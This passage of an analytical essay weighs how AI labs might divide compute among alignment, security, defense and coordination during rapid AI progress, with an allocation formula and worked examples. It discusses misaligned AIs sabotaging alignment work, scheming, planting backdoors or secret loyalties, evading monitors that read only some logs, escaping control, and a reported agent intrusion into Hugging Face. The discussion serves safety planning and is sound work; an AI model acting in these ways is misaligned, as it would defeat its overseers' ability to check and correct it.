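She would put AI labor into alignment, cyber defense, biological defense and helping people make better decisions together, such as by finding policies that many of them could accept. She calls alignment the foundation and doesn't rank the other three, but her view of what AI learns easily implies an order in time. AI improves fastest where success shows quickly and is hard to fake, as it is when a program either runs or crashes. It can learn to write a plan for making ten billion masks, because a reader can judge the plan in an afternoon. Learning to run the factories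 for a year is much harder. She therefore expects early help with alignment research that resembles ordinary machine learning, and much weaker help with negotiation, policy design and moral philosophy. At the time of the interview, AI was already speeding up her friends' safety research far more than her own work on grants and strategy.

She proposes using the AI's skill at AI research to fill the gaps by training models that are better at biodefense or negotiation. This would take compute from protective work for a while, and some of the training would probably make the models more capable in general. She accepts that going "a little bit further" with capabilities might be worth it if the gains favor defense.

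Cotra's main worry is still that companies will never make the shift. Wiblin's summary of the interview notes that none had committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labor. Even a willing company might spend the window debating, since large organizations are bad at abrupt changes. Some work also has to happen in sequence. If a theory needs four insights and each builds on the last, 100 copies of an AI can search for the next one together but can't start on the fourth. Misaligned AIs might also help only with capability research and quietly do bad work on everything else. Cotra considers this less likely because she is fairly optimistic about getting useful work out of early systems under close supervision. If it happened, people would have to slow down and solve the problems without AI's help.

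She would start now on work that takes years and gains little from AI, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. She would start spreading policy ideas now too, because officials won't think to ask an AI to work out the details of a treaty to slow AI and spend the time on safety until the idea is familiar. Governments also need to remove the rules that make it harder for them than for companies to adopt AI.

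### A company with a short lead

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project have written a more detailed order for one company. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes their notes, which they call a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and that its managers would slow down for several months to reduce the risk. They still think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result, because a few months isn't enough time to be sure of much.

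The order changes when AI makes AI research labor about three times as productive. Before that, the models are too weak to be a major danger by themselves or to transform safety research, so the company prepares. After that, models become very useful for safety work, but they may also be able to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing goals of their own. The company should then put safety research first when it allocates AI labor. This research includes finding ways to supervise models that nobody fully trusts, deliberately creating misaligned models to study, and building tests that show whether a method works.

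Buying time becomes a high priority once AI is good enough to help with it. AI might design technology for verifying an international agreement, help governments keep dangerous models from spreading, or demonstrate the risks so clearly that others become willing to slow down. Greenblatt and Larsen also list weapons research, which could extend a country's lead, but they admit it would be dangerous, partly because a misaligned AI might take control of the weapons.

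The company should stop making its models generally stronger once better alignment and some targeted training would be enough for them to take over safety research. It would then spend most of its lead making the models trustworthy enough before handing over the work, and leave the rest for the AIs to align their own successors. Because an hour of AI labor is worth more when the AI is more capable, the company should not stop earlier. The distillation calls the roadmap's explanation of this stopping point fuzzy and reconstructs the argument, which also assumes that supervision will keep the risk fairly low until then.

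Greenblatt and Larsen would stop earlier if supervision started to fail or if the lead were large. They would go further if the models' ability were limiting safety research, but they expect human understanding to be the limit by then, so stronger models would have to wait while people checked the research.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has passed the threefold mark. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2025, but that figure measures progress, which depends on chips as well as labor. A company could triple its research labor and still make less than three times the progress.

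The order depends largely on the size of the lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) covers scenarios from strong international cooperation to almost no support, and the time for safety work shrinks as support falls. The last column of the table is an inference from the time available and isn't part of Greenblatt's plans.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Order this suggests |
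|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | An agreement first, then all four uses, including defenses that need factories and trials |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Alignment research and protection of the models, with some physical defenses |
| C | The leading company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Alignment research, and monitoring of the AIs that do it |
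| D | Nobody; a small team works inside a company with limited compute | Little or none | The cheapest monitoring and alignment work that the team can get adopted |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E, the case with the least support. These are one researcher's judgments, but the gap is so large that a company with some influence on which plan applies might do more good by moving the world from Plan C to Plan B than by using its months under Plan C slightly better.

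### Alignment first

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labor on the alignment problem. He describes two feedback loops. In one, stronger AI does the research that makes AI stronger still. In the other, AI that people can safely use helps them make the next, stronger AI safe to use. If alignment research is limited by the speed of human work while capability research isn't, he expects the first loop to outpace the second until nobody can control the resulting AI, unless developers hold back a great deal.

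Work on training methods also carries over to later systems. Suppose AI goes through five generations during crunch time, and each has a 90 percent chance of passing good intentions on to the next. The chance that all five succeed is about 59 percent. A method that raised each step to 98 percent would raise the total to about 90 percent. A better training method could improve every later generation, including the AI labor used for defense and coordination, while a software patch protects only the program it fixes.

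This argument needs AI to be useful for alignment before it is too dangerous to use. In the range of capability that Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, AI can greatly improve safety but, given the precautions in place, can't disempower humanity. He isn't sure that this range exists, or that AI would stay in it for long before improving past it. The alignment work must also be good, and people must be able to tell that it is. The main objections he lists are that people may fail to evaluate the work correctly, that the AI may deliberately sabotage it, and that the AI may use the project to escape control. One reader of his essay compared the task to neuroscience, and doubted that people could tell a correct theory of how an AI's mind works from a subtly wrong one.

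Some researchers think the order is backwards, because people must make a radical advance in alignment themselves before they can use AI labor safely. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, went further in early 2024. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On that view, putting more AI copies on alignment research achieves little, and a long pause should come first.

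Experiments could change minds on both sides. Researchers could tell a capable model to sabotage some of its alignment research, mix the results with honest work, and ask expert reviewers to find the sabotage. If the reviewers missed most of it, people who want to put alignment research first should want better checking before running more copies of the model. If they caught nearly all of it, and agents also began to produce open-ended papers that experts accepted, the case for waiting would be much weaker. So far, agents have done well on problems that a program can score but badly on the two open-ended problems that experts judged. The evidence therefore supports giving alignment research first claim on only part of the safety share.

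### Security first

Model theft can undo safety work. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and wants to spend six of those months on alignment. If nothing leaks, it finishes three months ahead. If a rival copies its best model on the first day and has the chips to build on it, the two start level and the company finishes six months behind. The rival can also remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring.

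Besides stealing a model, an outsider could corrupt its goals during training. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, this could ruin a plan that ends with people trusting the model. The laboratory might align one system carefully, then hand its work to another that is secretly loyal to someone else. Greenblatt and Larsen see some hope that attackers won't be organized enough to do this, or that training later generations from fresh data will remove the loyalty, but counting on either would be reckless.

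Protecting model weights doesn't fit neatly into any of the four safety uses, and it probably needs less compute than its importance suggests, because much of the work is restricting who can access which computers. AI labor also helps quickly here, because the company is fixing its own systems. But an AI that builds the security systems may leave itself a way in. Greenblatt and Larsen want the AIs that do this work to be either well supervised or too weak to scheme, which is a reason to do as much of it as possible with today's models.

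The value of security also depends on how far behind the thieves are. Cotra expects the leading few companies to be within about a month of one another when crunch time begins. Stealing from a company that is a month ahead saves a rival a month, so it matters less than stealing from one that is a year ahead. The case for security is strongest for a country whose laboratories are far ahead of a well-equipped adversary, and weakest among American companies that are already close together.

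Poor security can also reduce what a company loses by slowing down. If China's progress came mostly from copying American models, an American company that slowed down early would slow China too. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company in that position might do best to go no faster than China would on its own. Knowing how much of a rival's progress depends on theft would therefore help a company decide how many resources to put into security and how fast to go. A company could also hire a skilled team to try to steal its model weights. If the team had a government's resources and still failed repeatedly, security could stop being the first priority.

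### Coordination first

Every other safety use benefits from more time, and an agreement to slow down could provide more of it than any laboratory can gain by using its chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more open development, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he calls a verified deal between the two countries the least bad plan he knows of.

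The clearest benefit of a delay is that experts would have more time to review AI work. The ten experts in the earlier example could together review 12 or 13 AI-written papers a week, or about 625 in a 50-week year. In ten years they could review more than 6,000 and also train other reviewers. Drug trials, factories and elections are also hard to speed up, so over a decade society could use AI labor that would mostly be wasted in a 12-month crunch time.

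The project acknowledges that time might not be enough. Under the plan, decisions are eventually handed to AIs, which would need good judgment on questions whose answers can't be tested. One of the people behind the scenario wrote in reply to a reader that this "may be very difficult and not happen by default". Their answer is largely that people would have many years with AIs of about human ability in which to work on it.

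Cotra would also stretch the dangerous year to ten years or more, but she would rather advance gradually than pause for a decade and then advance quickly. She sees a slowdown as a matter of degree, in which anywhere from nearly all to none of AI labor goes into making stronger AI. Any level in between frees some labor for protection, so agreeing to slow down and reserving a share of AI labor for safety are partly the same policy. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress on safety and accurate evaluation of the risks.

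It is much less clear that coordination should get chips first. The scarce inputs are trust between governments and the time of senior officials, and a negotiating team may only be able to use a few AI copies to draft treaty terms. Verification is the exception, because designing and attacking a system that lets inspectors check data centers could occupy a great many copies for months.

Putting coordination first makes sense only if the two governments could reach a deal in time and neither could cheat on a scale that mattered. If verification at one real data center held up while experts from both countries tried to defeat it, that would be better evidence for this than another statement of shared concern. If such tests kept failing, or if either government refused to allow them, the AI labor would be better spent on alignment and defense. An agreement with rivals is also worth more to a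 laboratory with a short lead, because a laboratory only a month ahead can't get much done by pausing alone.

### A spread across uses

Nobody knows which of these failures will come first, which is a reason to do some of everything. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* illustrates this with Google's safety plan from April 2025, which it describes as the best of any leading company's. The post lists eight conditions that the plan depends on and argues that if one fails, the whole plan fails. If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all eight hold would be about 43 percent.

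There are two reasons to spread labor and compute across safety uses, and they call for different splits. If success in any one use is enough, the others serve as backups. Two independent plans with a 50 percent chance each give a 75 percent chance that at least one works. If every use must succeed, one can't serve as a backup for another, and the next unit of compute should go wherever it most reduces the overall chance of failure. For example, a laboratory with excellent alignment research but weak security should spend it on security.

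In both cases, diminishing returns are a reason to spread AI labor and compute across several safety uses. The agents that worked on ten alignment failures made most of their progress early, so some of their later compute might have done more good elsewhere. Carlsmith also expects safety to come from many separate improvements by many different people and systems, with no single improvement having to be decisive.

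Dividing AI labor among several safety uses gives less protection if one cause can spoil them all. As Cotra points out, a misaligned model would have a reason to do bad work on every use. A laboratory that divided copies of such a model among the four uses would get bad work on all four. Spreading the work across different models, or keeping some people working without AI, would be a better hedge against this than spreading it across topics.

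Some uses also need a minimum amount of labor or compute to work at all. If agents can tell which logs a monitor reads, a monitor that reads only a tenth of them leaves agents free to misbehave in the rest. Similarly, running half a vaccine trial doesn't show whether the vaccine works. Someone who favors spreading resources across uses should change their mind if marginal returns are very unequal, for instance if a modest trial showed that doubling the compute for one use halved a measured risk while doubling it for the others did almost nothing.

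### When the danger peaks

The extra work needed to make an AI system of a given ability safe, called the "safety tax," probably doesn't rise steadily as AI improves. It may be highest when AI is moderately better than people. A system about as able as a person would find it hard to build a secret power base or run a leading laboratory in hiding, because companies have far more chips and would be looking for it. By the time AI is vastly smarter than people, researchers should have had a lot of practice aligning strong systems, and perhaps a theory of how to do it.

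Capability research is also most likely to outpace alignment research in the middle period. AI may automate capability research sooner because it has clearer measures of success, while good alignment work needs judgment that is harder to train. A still stronger AI might have that judgment too, and the balance between the two would then depend mostly on how people divided the compute.

If this is right, a laboratory shouldn't judge its safety share by how well things go in the early stage, when a small share may be enough. Alignment research, monitoring and the agreements that let companies slow down together all have to be ready for a later, harder stage. Carlsmith makes a related case for slowing down inside the sweet spot rather than before it. If the world will tolerate only a few months of restraint, those months are more useful when AI can do a great deal of safety work. He doubts this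 premise, though. Practice at slowing down might make later slowdowns easier, and people who race toward danger while promising to stop at the last moment are hard to believe.

He also suggests that different uses may have different sweet spots, and that AI might help with coordination at a lower level of ability than it needs for alignment research, which would move coordination earlier in the order. Cotra's view of what AI learns easily suggests the reverse, since negotiation gives slow and ambiguous feedback. Researchers could help settle this by testing the same models in mock negotiations and on open alignment problems, and measuring how much time the models save on each.

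The early stage carries risks too. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, well before AI had outclassed human experts at everything, though nothing suggests that they could have seized lasting control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a takeover by people using AI probably becomes possible before a takeover by AI alone, since an AI with human accomplices starts with their money, offices and authority. Better AI couldn't easily undo such a takeover later, because the people who had seized power would control that AI too.

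### What cannot wait for better AI

Postponing some work makes sense. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, paying people to look for drug candidates now finds them only a few years sooner. Forethought would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, but it disputes the general idea that the world should solve alignment and let an aligned superintelligence handle the rest.

Some opportunities disappear before superintelligence arrives. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may last. Rivals can most easily agree to share power while nobody knows who will win. Each of two rivals might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, but once one has built superintelligence, it has no reason to share. Unlike alignment research, this kind of coordination has a deadline, so it should come early even if it uses almost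 no compute.

Other work takes a long time. Treaties and new institutions can take years, and so can teaching officials enough to make good decisions under pressure. Voters and shareholders need months or years to replace a leader they don't trust with powerful AI. A few extra copies of a model won't shorten any of this by much, and crunch time may be too short to finish work that starts then.

Early work can also make later AI labor more useful. People can collect data for training models on biodefense, write precise research questions and build the software that lets agents work on them. Forethought thinks that getting AI's help even a few months sooner could be enormously valuable when change is very fast. A test that experts build this year might guide the work of thousands of AI copies next year, so today's scarce labor may be better used to build tests than to run them.

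Laboratories should probably start by protecting their weights, building tests and helping to develop verification while AI is still fairly weak. Once AI speeds research up considerably, alignment research that people can check should take the largest share of labor and compute, and monitoring should grow with the number of agents. Governments have more reason to begin with stockpiles and agreements, which laboratories are unlikely to fund. A laboratory should change this order if its security proves weak, reviewers can't catch sabotage, or an agreement suddenly seems within reach.

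Someone has to notice when it is time to change the order. If a company recognized the start of a 12-month crunch time three months late, it would have only nine months left. Greenblatt and Larsen use the threefold speedup of research labor as their marker, while Forethought suggests agreeing in advance on one, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Cotra would like companies to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, and how much of their internal AI labor goes to safety. She would also like them to increase the AI labor going to safety in steps as the models improve, so that crunch time doesn't require one huge jump.

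## How would one calculate a split?

A planner can calculate a split by estimating how much risk each safety use would remove for the compute it gets. Arguments about which use should come first are partly disagreements about these estimates. The standard rule in economics is to move compute between uses until the marginal return is the same in each. If the last unit given to monitoring removed twice as much risk as the last unit given to alignment research, moving a unit from research to monitoring would lower the total risk, and the planner could keep moving units until it no longer helped. Some uses may get nothing, because even their first unit would remove less risk than the last unit does elsewhere.

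### The formula

To apply the rule, the planner needs to know how risk falls as spending rises. A simple assumption is that each unit of compute removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. If a use faces a risk of h when nobody spends anything on it, the risk after spending x units is

h × exp(−x/k)

Here k is the compute needed to cut the risk by a factor of e, about 2.7. After k units of compute, 37 percent of the risk remains, and after 2k units, 14 percent remains. Halving the risk takes about 0.7k units.

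The chance of avoiding catastrophe, or survival for short, is exp(−total risk). If the only risk were 0.6, survival would be 55 percent. Independent risks add on this scale, so the total can be more than one. The split with the lowest total risk has the highest survival.

The marginal return is the rate at which risk falls as x grows, which is (h/k) × exp(−x/k). It starts at h/k and shrinks as spending rises. In the best split it has the same value, λ, in every use that gets any compute:

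(h/k) × exp(−x/k) = λ, and therefore x = k × ln(h/(kλ))

A use whose h/k is below λ gets nothing. The planner then chooses λ so that the amounts add up to the budget, B. Summing over the uses that get compute gives

ln λ = (sum of k × ln(h/k) − B) / (sum of k)

The planner guesses which uses will get compute, calculates λ, and checks that h/k is above λ for those uses and below it for the rest. If the check fails, the planner adds or drops a use and tries again.

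The US Navy worked on the same problem when it searched for submarines. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes the method, which Bernard Koopman wrote up in 1946. An object lies in one of several areas of sea, and the searcher has a limited length of track to cover. Because a random path keeps crossing water it has already covered, the chance of missing the object falls exponentially with effort. The probability that the object is in an area corresponds to h, and the size of the area determines k. Copies of a model looking for alignment ideas may have similarly diminishing returns, since they will increasingly try things that other copies have tried.

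The exponential curve is an assumption. Engler notes that it suits military searches but not prospecting for minerals or oil. He also describes a 1961 method by Jacques de Guenin that handles other curves. Gan, who treats all safety work as one stock of knowledge, assumes square-root returns. As long as returns diminish, the planner can still equalize marginal returns, but the formula for x changes.

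### An invented example

Suppose a lab has 60 units of compute for safety and might later have 120. The values of h and k below are invented.

| Use | h | k | Return at the start (h/k) | Best split of 60 | Best split of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.6 | 40 | 0.015 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Defense | 0.3 | 20 | 0.015 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Evaluation | 0.2 | 10 | 0.020 | 11.0 | 17.5 |
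| Coordination | 0.2 | 40 | 0.005 | 0 | 14.6 |

With 60 units, the planner might guess that every use except coordination gets compute. The three values of k add up to 70, and the sum of k × ln(h/k) is −291.1, so ln λ = (−291.1 − 60)/70 = −5.016 and λ = 0.0066. The guess was right because λ is above coordination's 0.005. Alignment research gets 40 × ln(0.015/0.0066), or about 32.6 units.

| Plan | Total risk | Survival |
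|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 1.30 | 27% |
| 60 units, all on alignment research | 0.83 | 43% |
| 60 units, split evenly | 0.74 | 48% |
| 60 units, best split | 0.66 | 51% |
| 120 units, split evenly | 0.45 | 63% |
| 120 units, best split | 0.38 | 68% |

Evaluation starts with a third as much risk as alignment research, but it gets the first 2.9 units because those units remove more risk there. After that, alignment research, defense and evaluation share each new unit in the ratio 4:2:1, the ratio of their values of k. Coordination gets compute only when the budget passes about 80 units. The best split of 60 units leaves all of coordination's risk in place, even though it is three times the remaining evaluation risk, because removing it would take too much compute.

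With these inputs, an even split achieves about 85 percent of the gain of the best split, while putting everything on alignment research does considerably worse. Doubling the budget from 60 to 120 units and dividing it evenly would achieve more than dividing the original 60 in the best way.

The laboratory doesn't need to know its final budget in advance. If it splits 60 units in the best way and later gets 60 more, it can reach the best split of 120 by adding 25.9 to alignment research, 13.0 to defense, 6.5 to evaluation and 14.6 to coordination. Koopman noticed this property in 1946. This holds as long as h and k stay the same, and better AI could change both.

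### When the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that the uses don't affect one another, that every unit helps a little, and that people can use everything the compute produces. The table shows how the best split of 60 units changes when one of these assumptions fails, or when compute can't remove all of the risk.

| Change | Alignment research | Defense | Evaluation | Coordination | Survival |
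|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 0 | 51% |
| Each unit of evaluation makes alignment research 2% more productive | 29.9 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 0 | 54% |
| Defense achieves nothing with less than 25 units | 25.7 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 0 | 51% |
| Reviewers can check only 20 units of alignment research | 20.0 | 23.2 | 14.5 | 2.4 | 50% |
| Compute can remove only half of the alignment risk | 19.1 | 23.4 | 14.6 | 2.9 | 44% |

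Better tests help a laboratory recognize good alignment work, so evaluation can reduce risk indirectly as well as directly. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) studies a similar choice, in which a searcher can either look for an object or make it easier to find, for example by cutting the grass before looking for a lost ball. In the compute example, the alignment risk becomes 0.6 × exp(−a(1 + 0.02v)/40), where a is the compute for alignment research and v the compute for evaluation. The best split now gives evaluation five more units and alignment research almost three fewer, even though each unit of alignment research does more. The planner would lose little by ignoring the link, since the original split would still give a 53.8 percent chance of survival, compared with 54.2 percent for the new one.

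The split also depends on how far one use can replace another. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a philanthropic funder that divides its money between safety research and influence over how companies develop AI. When either can fully replace the other, the optimal split puts nearly all the money into research, because the paper assumes research is cheaper. When neither can replace the other, the funder has to spend heavily on influence, which is in shorter supply.

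The marginal rule is unreliable when a use has a minimum useful size, because the first units return nothing. The planner has to compare the best split that includes the use with the best split that leaves it out. In the example, defense is worth giving compute to if it needs 25 units to achieve anything. If it needed more than about 36, the laboratory would do better to use all its compute elsewhere. If four uses each had a minimum, there would be 16 combinations to compare, which a computer can do easily.

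O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, found evidence of such thresholds. Specialists rated eight research areas as highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. The areas included hardware that protects a model's weights while the model runs, and methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows. Cook and Corlouer assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. In their model, a funder with little money saves until it can afford to reach the steep part.

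When review time limits how much alignment research is useful, any compute beyond that limit should go to other uses. The last unit of alignment research below the limit removes almost twice as much risk as the last unit elsewhere, 0.0091 compared with 0.0047. Raising the limit by one unit would therefore reduce risk by roughly the difference, 0.0044. If an automatic checker needed 2 units of compute and let reviewers handle 10 more units of alignment research, it would reduce risk by much more than spending those 2 units elsewhere.

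Some risk may remain however much anyone spends. The economic model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) adds such a floor to the same exponential curve. Its baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the extinction risk from AI. Applying that assumption to alignment research alone cuts the compute alignment receives by more than 40 percent. A planner who believes that today's AI labor cannot solve most of the alignment problem should therefore give it less compute, even if misalignment is by far the biggest danger.

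### When h and k are uncertain

A planner who is unsure of h can use the average of the estimates, because risk is proportional to h. If half of the planner's advisers put coordination's starting risk at 0.1 and half put it at 0.3, the planner can use 0.2.

When k is uncertain, one should average the marginal returns under its possible values, not k itself. Suppose advisers agree that coordination's h is 0.2, but its k is equally likely to be 10 or 40. Using the average k, 25, would give coordination 3.5 of the 60 units. Averaging the marginal returns gives it 6.6, leaving 28.9 for alignment research, 14.4 for defense and 10.1 for evaluation. Compared with spending nothing on coordination, this split raises survival by 2.7 percentage points if k is 10 and lowers it by 0.8 points if k is 40.

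The same method can be used to estimate the value of learning k. If the laboratory knew the right k in advance, its average survival would rise by another half a point, about as much as it would with 1.4 more units of compute. A trial that used five units to determine k would therefore lower average survival overall, unless it also did useful coordination work.

### Where the numbers could come from

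The values of h are guesses because they describe catastrophes that haven't happened. Experiments can come closer to measuring k. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents made about 80 percent of their progress in the first 12 of 48 hours. On the exponential curve, that means a k of about 7.5 hours for a team of five. But this k is for a test score, and the k for the risk could be much larger, because the later gains on some of those tests hardly made the models safer.

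Published models have the same difficulty. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs that users can set, and Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Jones considers values from 0 to 99 percent for the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's national income would eliminate. In his model, the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

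Expert surveys mostly produce rankings. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million would bring, then multiplied the two averages. The product roughly corresponds to h/k. It suggests where the first money should go, but not when to move on to the next area. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, which gives some support to funding evaluation early. The survey left out governance, and therefore most of coordination.

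The ranking is also fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, predicting what abilities larger models will have, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, it would have dropped below the fifth-ranked area. Respondents rated only the fields they knew, and may have favored them.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank security projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI ranked first for importance. A shared collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but wasn't among the ten most important projects. The two rankings differ much as h and h/k do, and a planner who funded projects in order of importance could spend the money badly. Several people behind the study work for Irregular, a company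 that tests the security of AI systems, and standards for such tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The study discloses this interest, and independent reviewers checked its recommendations for bias.

A few people have published splits. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* recommends about eight times as much effort on alignment as on control, a ratio based on weighing arguments rather than on a formula. Control means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and it overlaps with monitoring. In the invented example, alignment research gets only about three times as much compute as evaluation, but evaluation there also includes testing models for dangerous abilities.

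In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder does best by spending roughly half its money on research and half on influence, whether AI arrives early or late and whether safety proves easy or hard. They warn that different assumptions about diminishing returns could easily change this split. Cook later ran the model with random values for nearly all the inputs, but he fixed the split at half and half, so those runs don't test whether it is best. None of these sources shows how to divide a laboratory's compute among the four safety uses.

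Planners also have to consider what others will do. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies have had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so some outside funding may only replace work companies would have done anyway. In the invented example, if someone else were certain to spend 10 units on evaluation, the planner should put only 2.5 of the 60 units there.

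Planners could get better inputs by asking experts what fraction of a risk would remain after 10, 30 or 100 units of compute. If an expert thinks that 20 units would cut a risk by 40 percent, k is 20/ln(1/0.6), or about 39. Answers for several amounts would also show whether the expert expects the risk to fall along an exponential curve or expects a minimum useful amount of compute.

The planner often only needs to know whether k is above or below a threshold. With 60 units, coordination should get some compute if its k is below about 30, assuming h is 0.2. The planner can therefore ask experts whether 30 units would remove more than 63 percent of the coordination risk. If nearly all of them say no, a more precise estimate of k wouldn't change the split.

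## How much compute should go to safety, who should give it up, and when?

The marginal rule divides a safety budget among uses, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be or whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built his model to compare those two sources. The model covers one laboratory's progress from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, with a regulator setting the laboratory's compute shares. The regulator tries to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI while limiting customers' losses and delays to stronger models.

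### Compute, knowledge and danger

Call the shares of compute x for capability research, s for safety and i for customers. At full speed, meaning without regulation, they are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability is an index, F, that runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. It advances each month by

p × √(x × K)

Here K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months, and p is the research productivity of its best model, which rises tenfold over the period. Progress accelerates because both grow. At full speed the laboratory needs about 15 months to reach F = 0.5 and three more to reach F = 1.

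Suppose the laboratory halves capability research's share of compute to 25 percent. Research speed scales with the square root of compute, so it falls to 1/√2, or 71 percent, of its former level. If compute never grew, 18 months of work would take 18 × √2 = 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. But when compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every 12, so the research done by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed this reaches 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 by month 18. To do the same research, the slower laboratory needs this expression to reach 1.83 × √2 = 2.59, which happens at month 22.1. The delay is only 4.1 months because the laboratory has more chips for the later work.

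Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/5%))

Gan measures S by the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger, and a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of compute removes about 8 percent of that danger. Raising the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by a fifth, and putting every chip into safety speeds it up by a factor of only 2.7.

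The danger in any month is

(state risk + step risk × pace) × exp(−S)

State risk builds up for as long as a model of a given ability is in use, because longer use gives it more chances to act against its developers. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, whatever the speed. Slowing down therefore gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each level, but it also exposes the laboratory to state risk for more months. Gan assumes that the two kinds of risk contribute equally at full speed and that three quarters of the total risk falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes up the last three months. The monthly risks add up to H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75 percent.

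Customers value services in proportion to the square root of their compute multiplied by the quality of the model, so each unit of compute they lose reduces that value by more than the one before. In Gan's main case, the regulator can take away up to 11.5 percent of the services that customers would receive during the 18 months at full speed, or about two months' worth. It also can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. Gan took the 12-month limit from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

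### What the same sacrifice buys early and late

If the customers' share of compute is held constant over time, an 11.5 percent loss of services corresponds to cutting that share from 45 to about 35 percent, because √(35.2/45) is about 0.885. The safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so stronger models arrive on their original dates. The next table compares this plan with others that cause customers the same loss but use more of the compute early. Gan reports most of the figures, and the 14.2 percent follows from his result that total danger scales in proportion.

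| Safety share | Risk if full speed carries 75% | Risk if full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The third plan switches when F reaches 0.3, in month 12. By then the laboratory has learned 1.64 times as fast as usual for a year, which adds about 0.66 to S and cuts the danger in the remaining months by nearly half. Customers lose 27 percent of their services during that year, but because compute and model quality are still low, the year accounts for only about 43 percent of services over the whole period. Customers therefore lose 11.5 percent of services overall.

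"Early" refers more to capability than to dates. The last plan does not reach its 5 percent minimum until F is 0.5, around month 15 of 18. Under that plan, the laboratory spends heavily on safety for most of the period and cuts back just before the final acceleration.

### Customers or capability research

Taking compute from capability research reduces danger more than taking the same amount from customers, because it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research releases when the period ends.

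That second cost depends on whether customers can use the released compute. Gan considers two extremes. In one, customers can use all of it immediately, and their share jumps to 95 percent. In the other, the chips suit training, and their share stays at 45 percent. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety when safety already has 14.8 percent. It gives lost services as a share of all services over the whole period.

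| Where the point comes from | Delay at the end | Services lost | Cut in total danger (H) | Cut per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | None | 1.3% | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use the released compute | 0.11 months | 2.1% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.11 months | 1.2% | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Safety compute can come from customers or from capability research, but taking it from capability research delays the end of the period. If customers would hold more than 63.5 percent of compute after the period ends, they lose less per unit of danger removed by giving up compute now, because finishing on time is worth so much to them. Below that share, delay hurts them little, and they lose less if the compute comes from capability research.

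The 63.5 percent figure depends on several inputs that nobody has measured well. One is how quickly extra compute becomes less valuable to customers. If the value of services rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, moving compute from services to capability research sacrifices less value, however much compute customers can use. Gan cites estimates that demand for AI tokens rises only slightly more than proportionally as prices fall, which would suggest that value diminishes even faster. But these are short-run estimates, and businesses may find many more uses for AI over several years.

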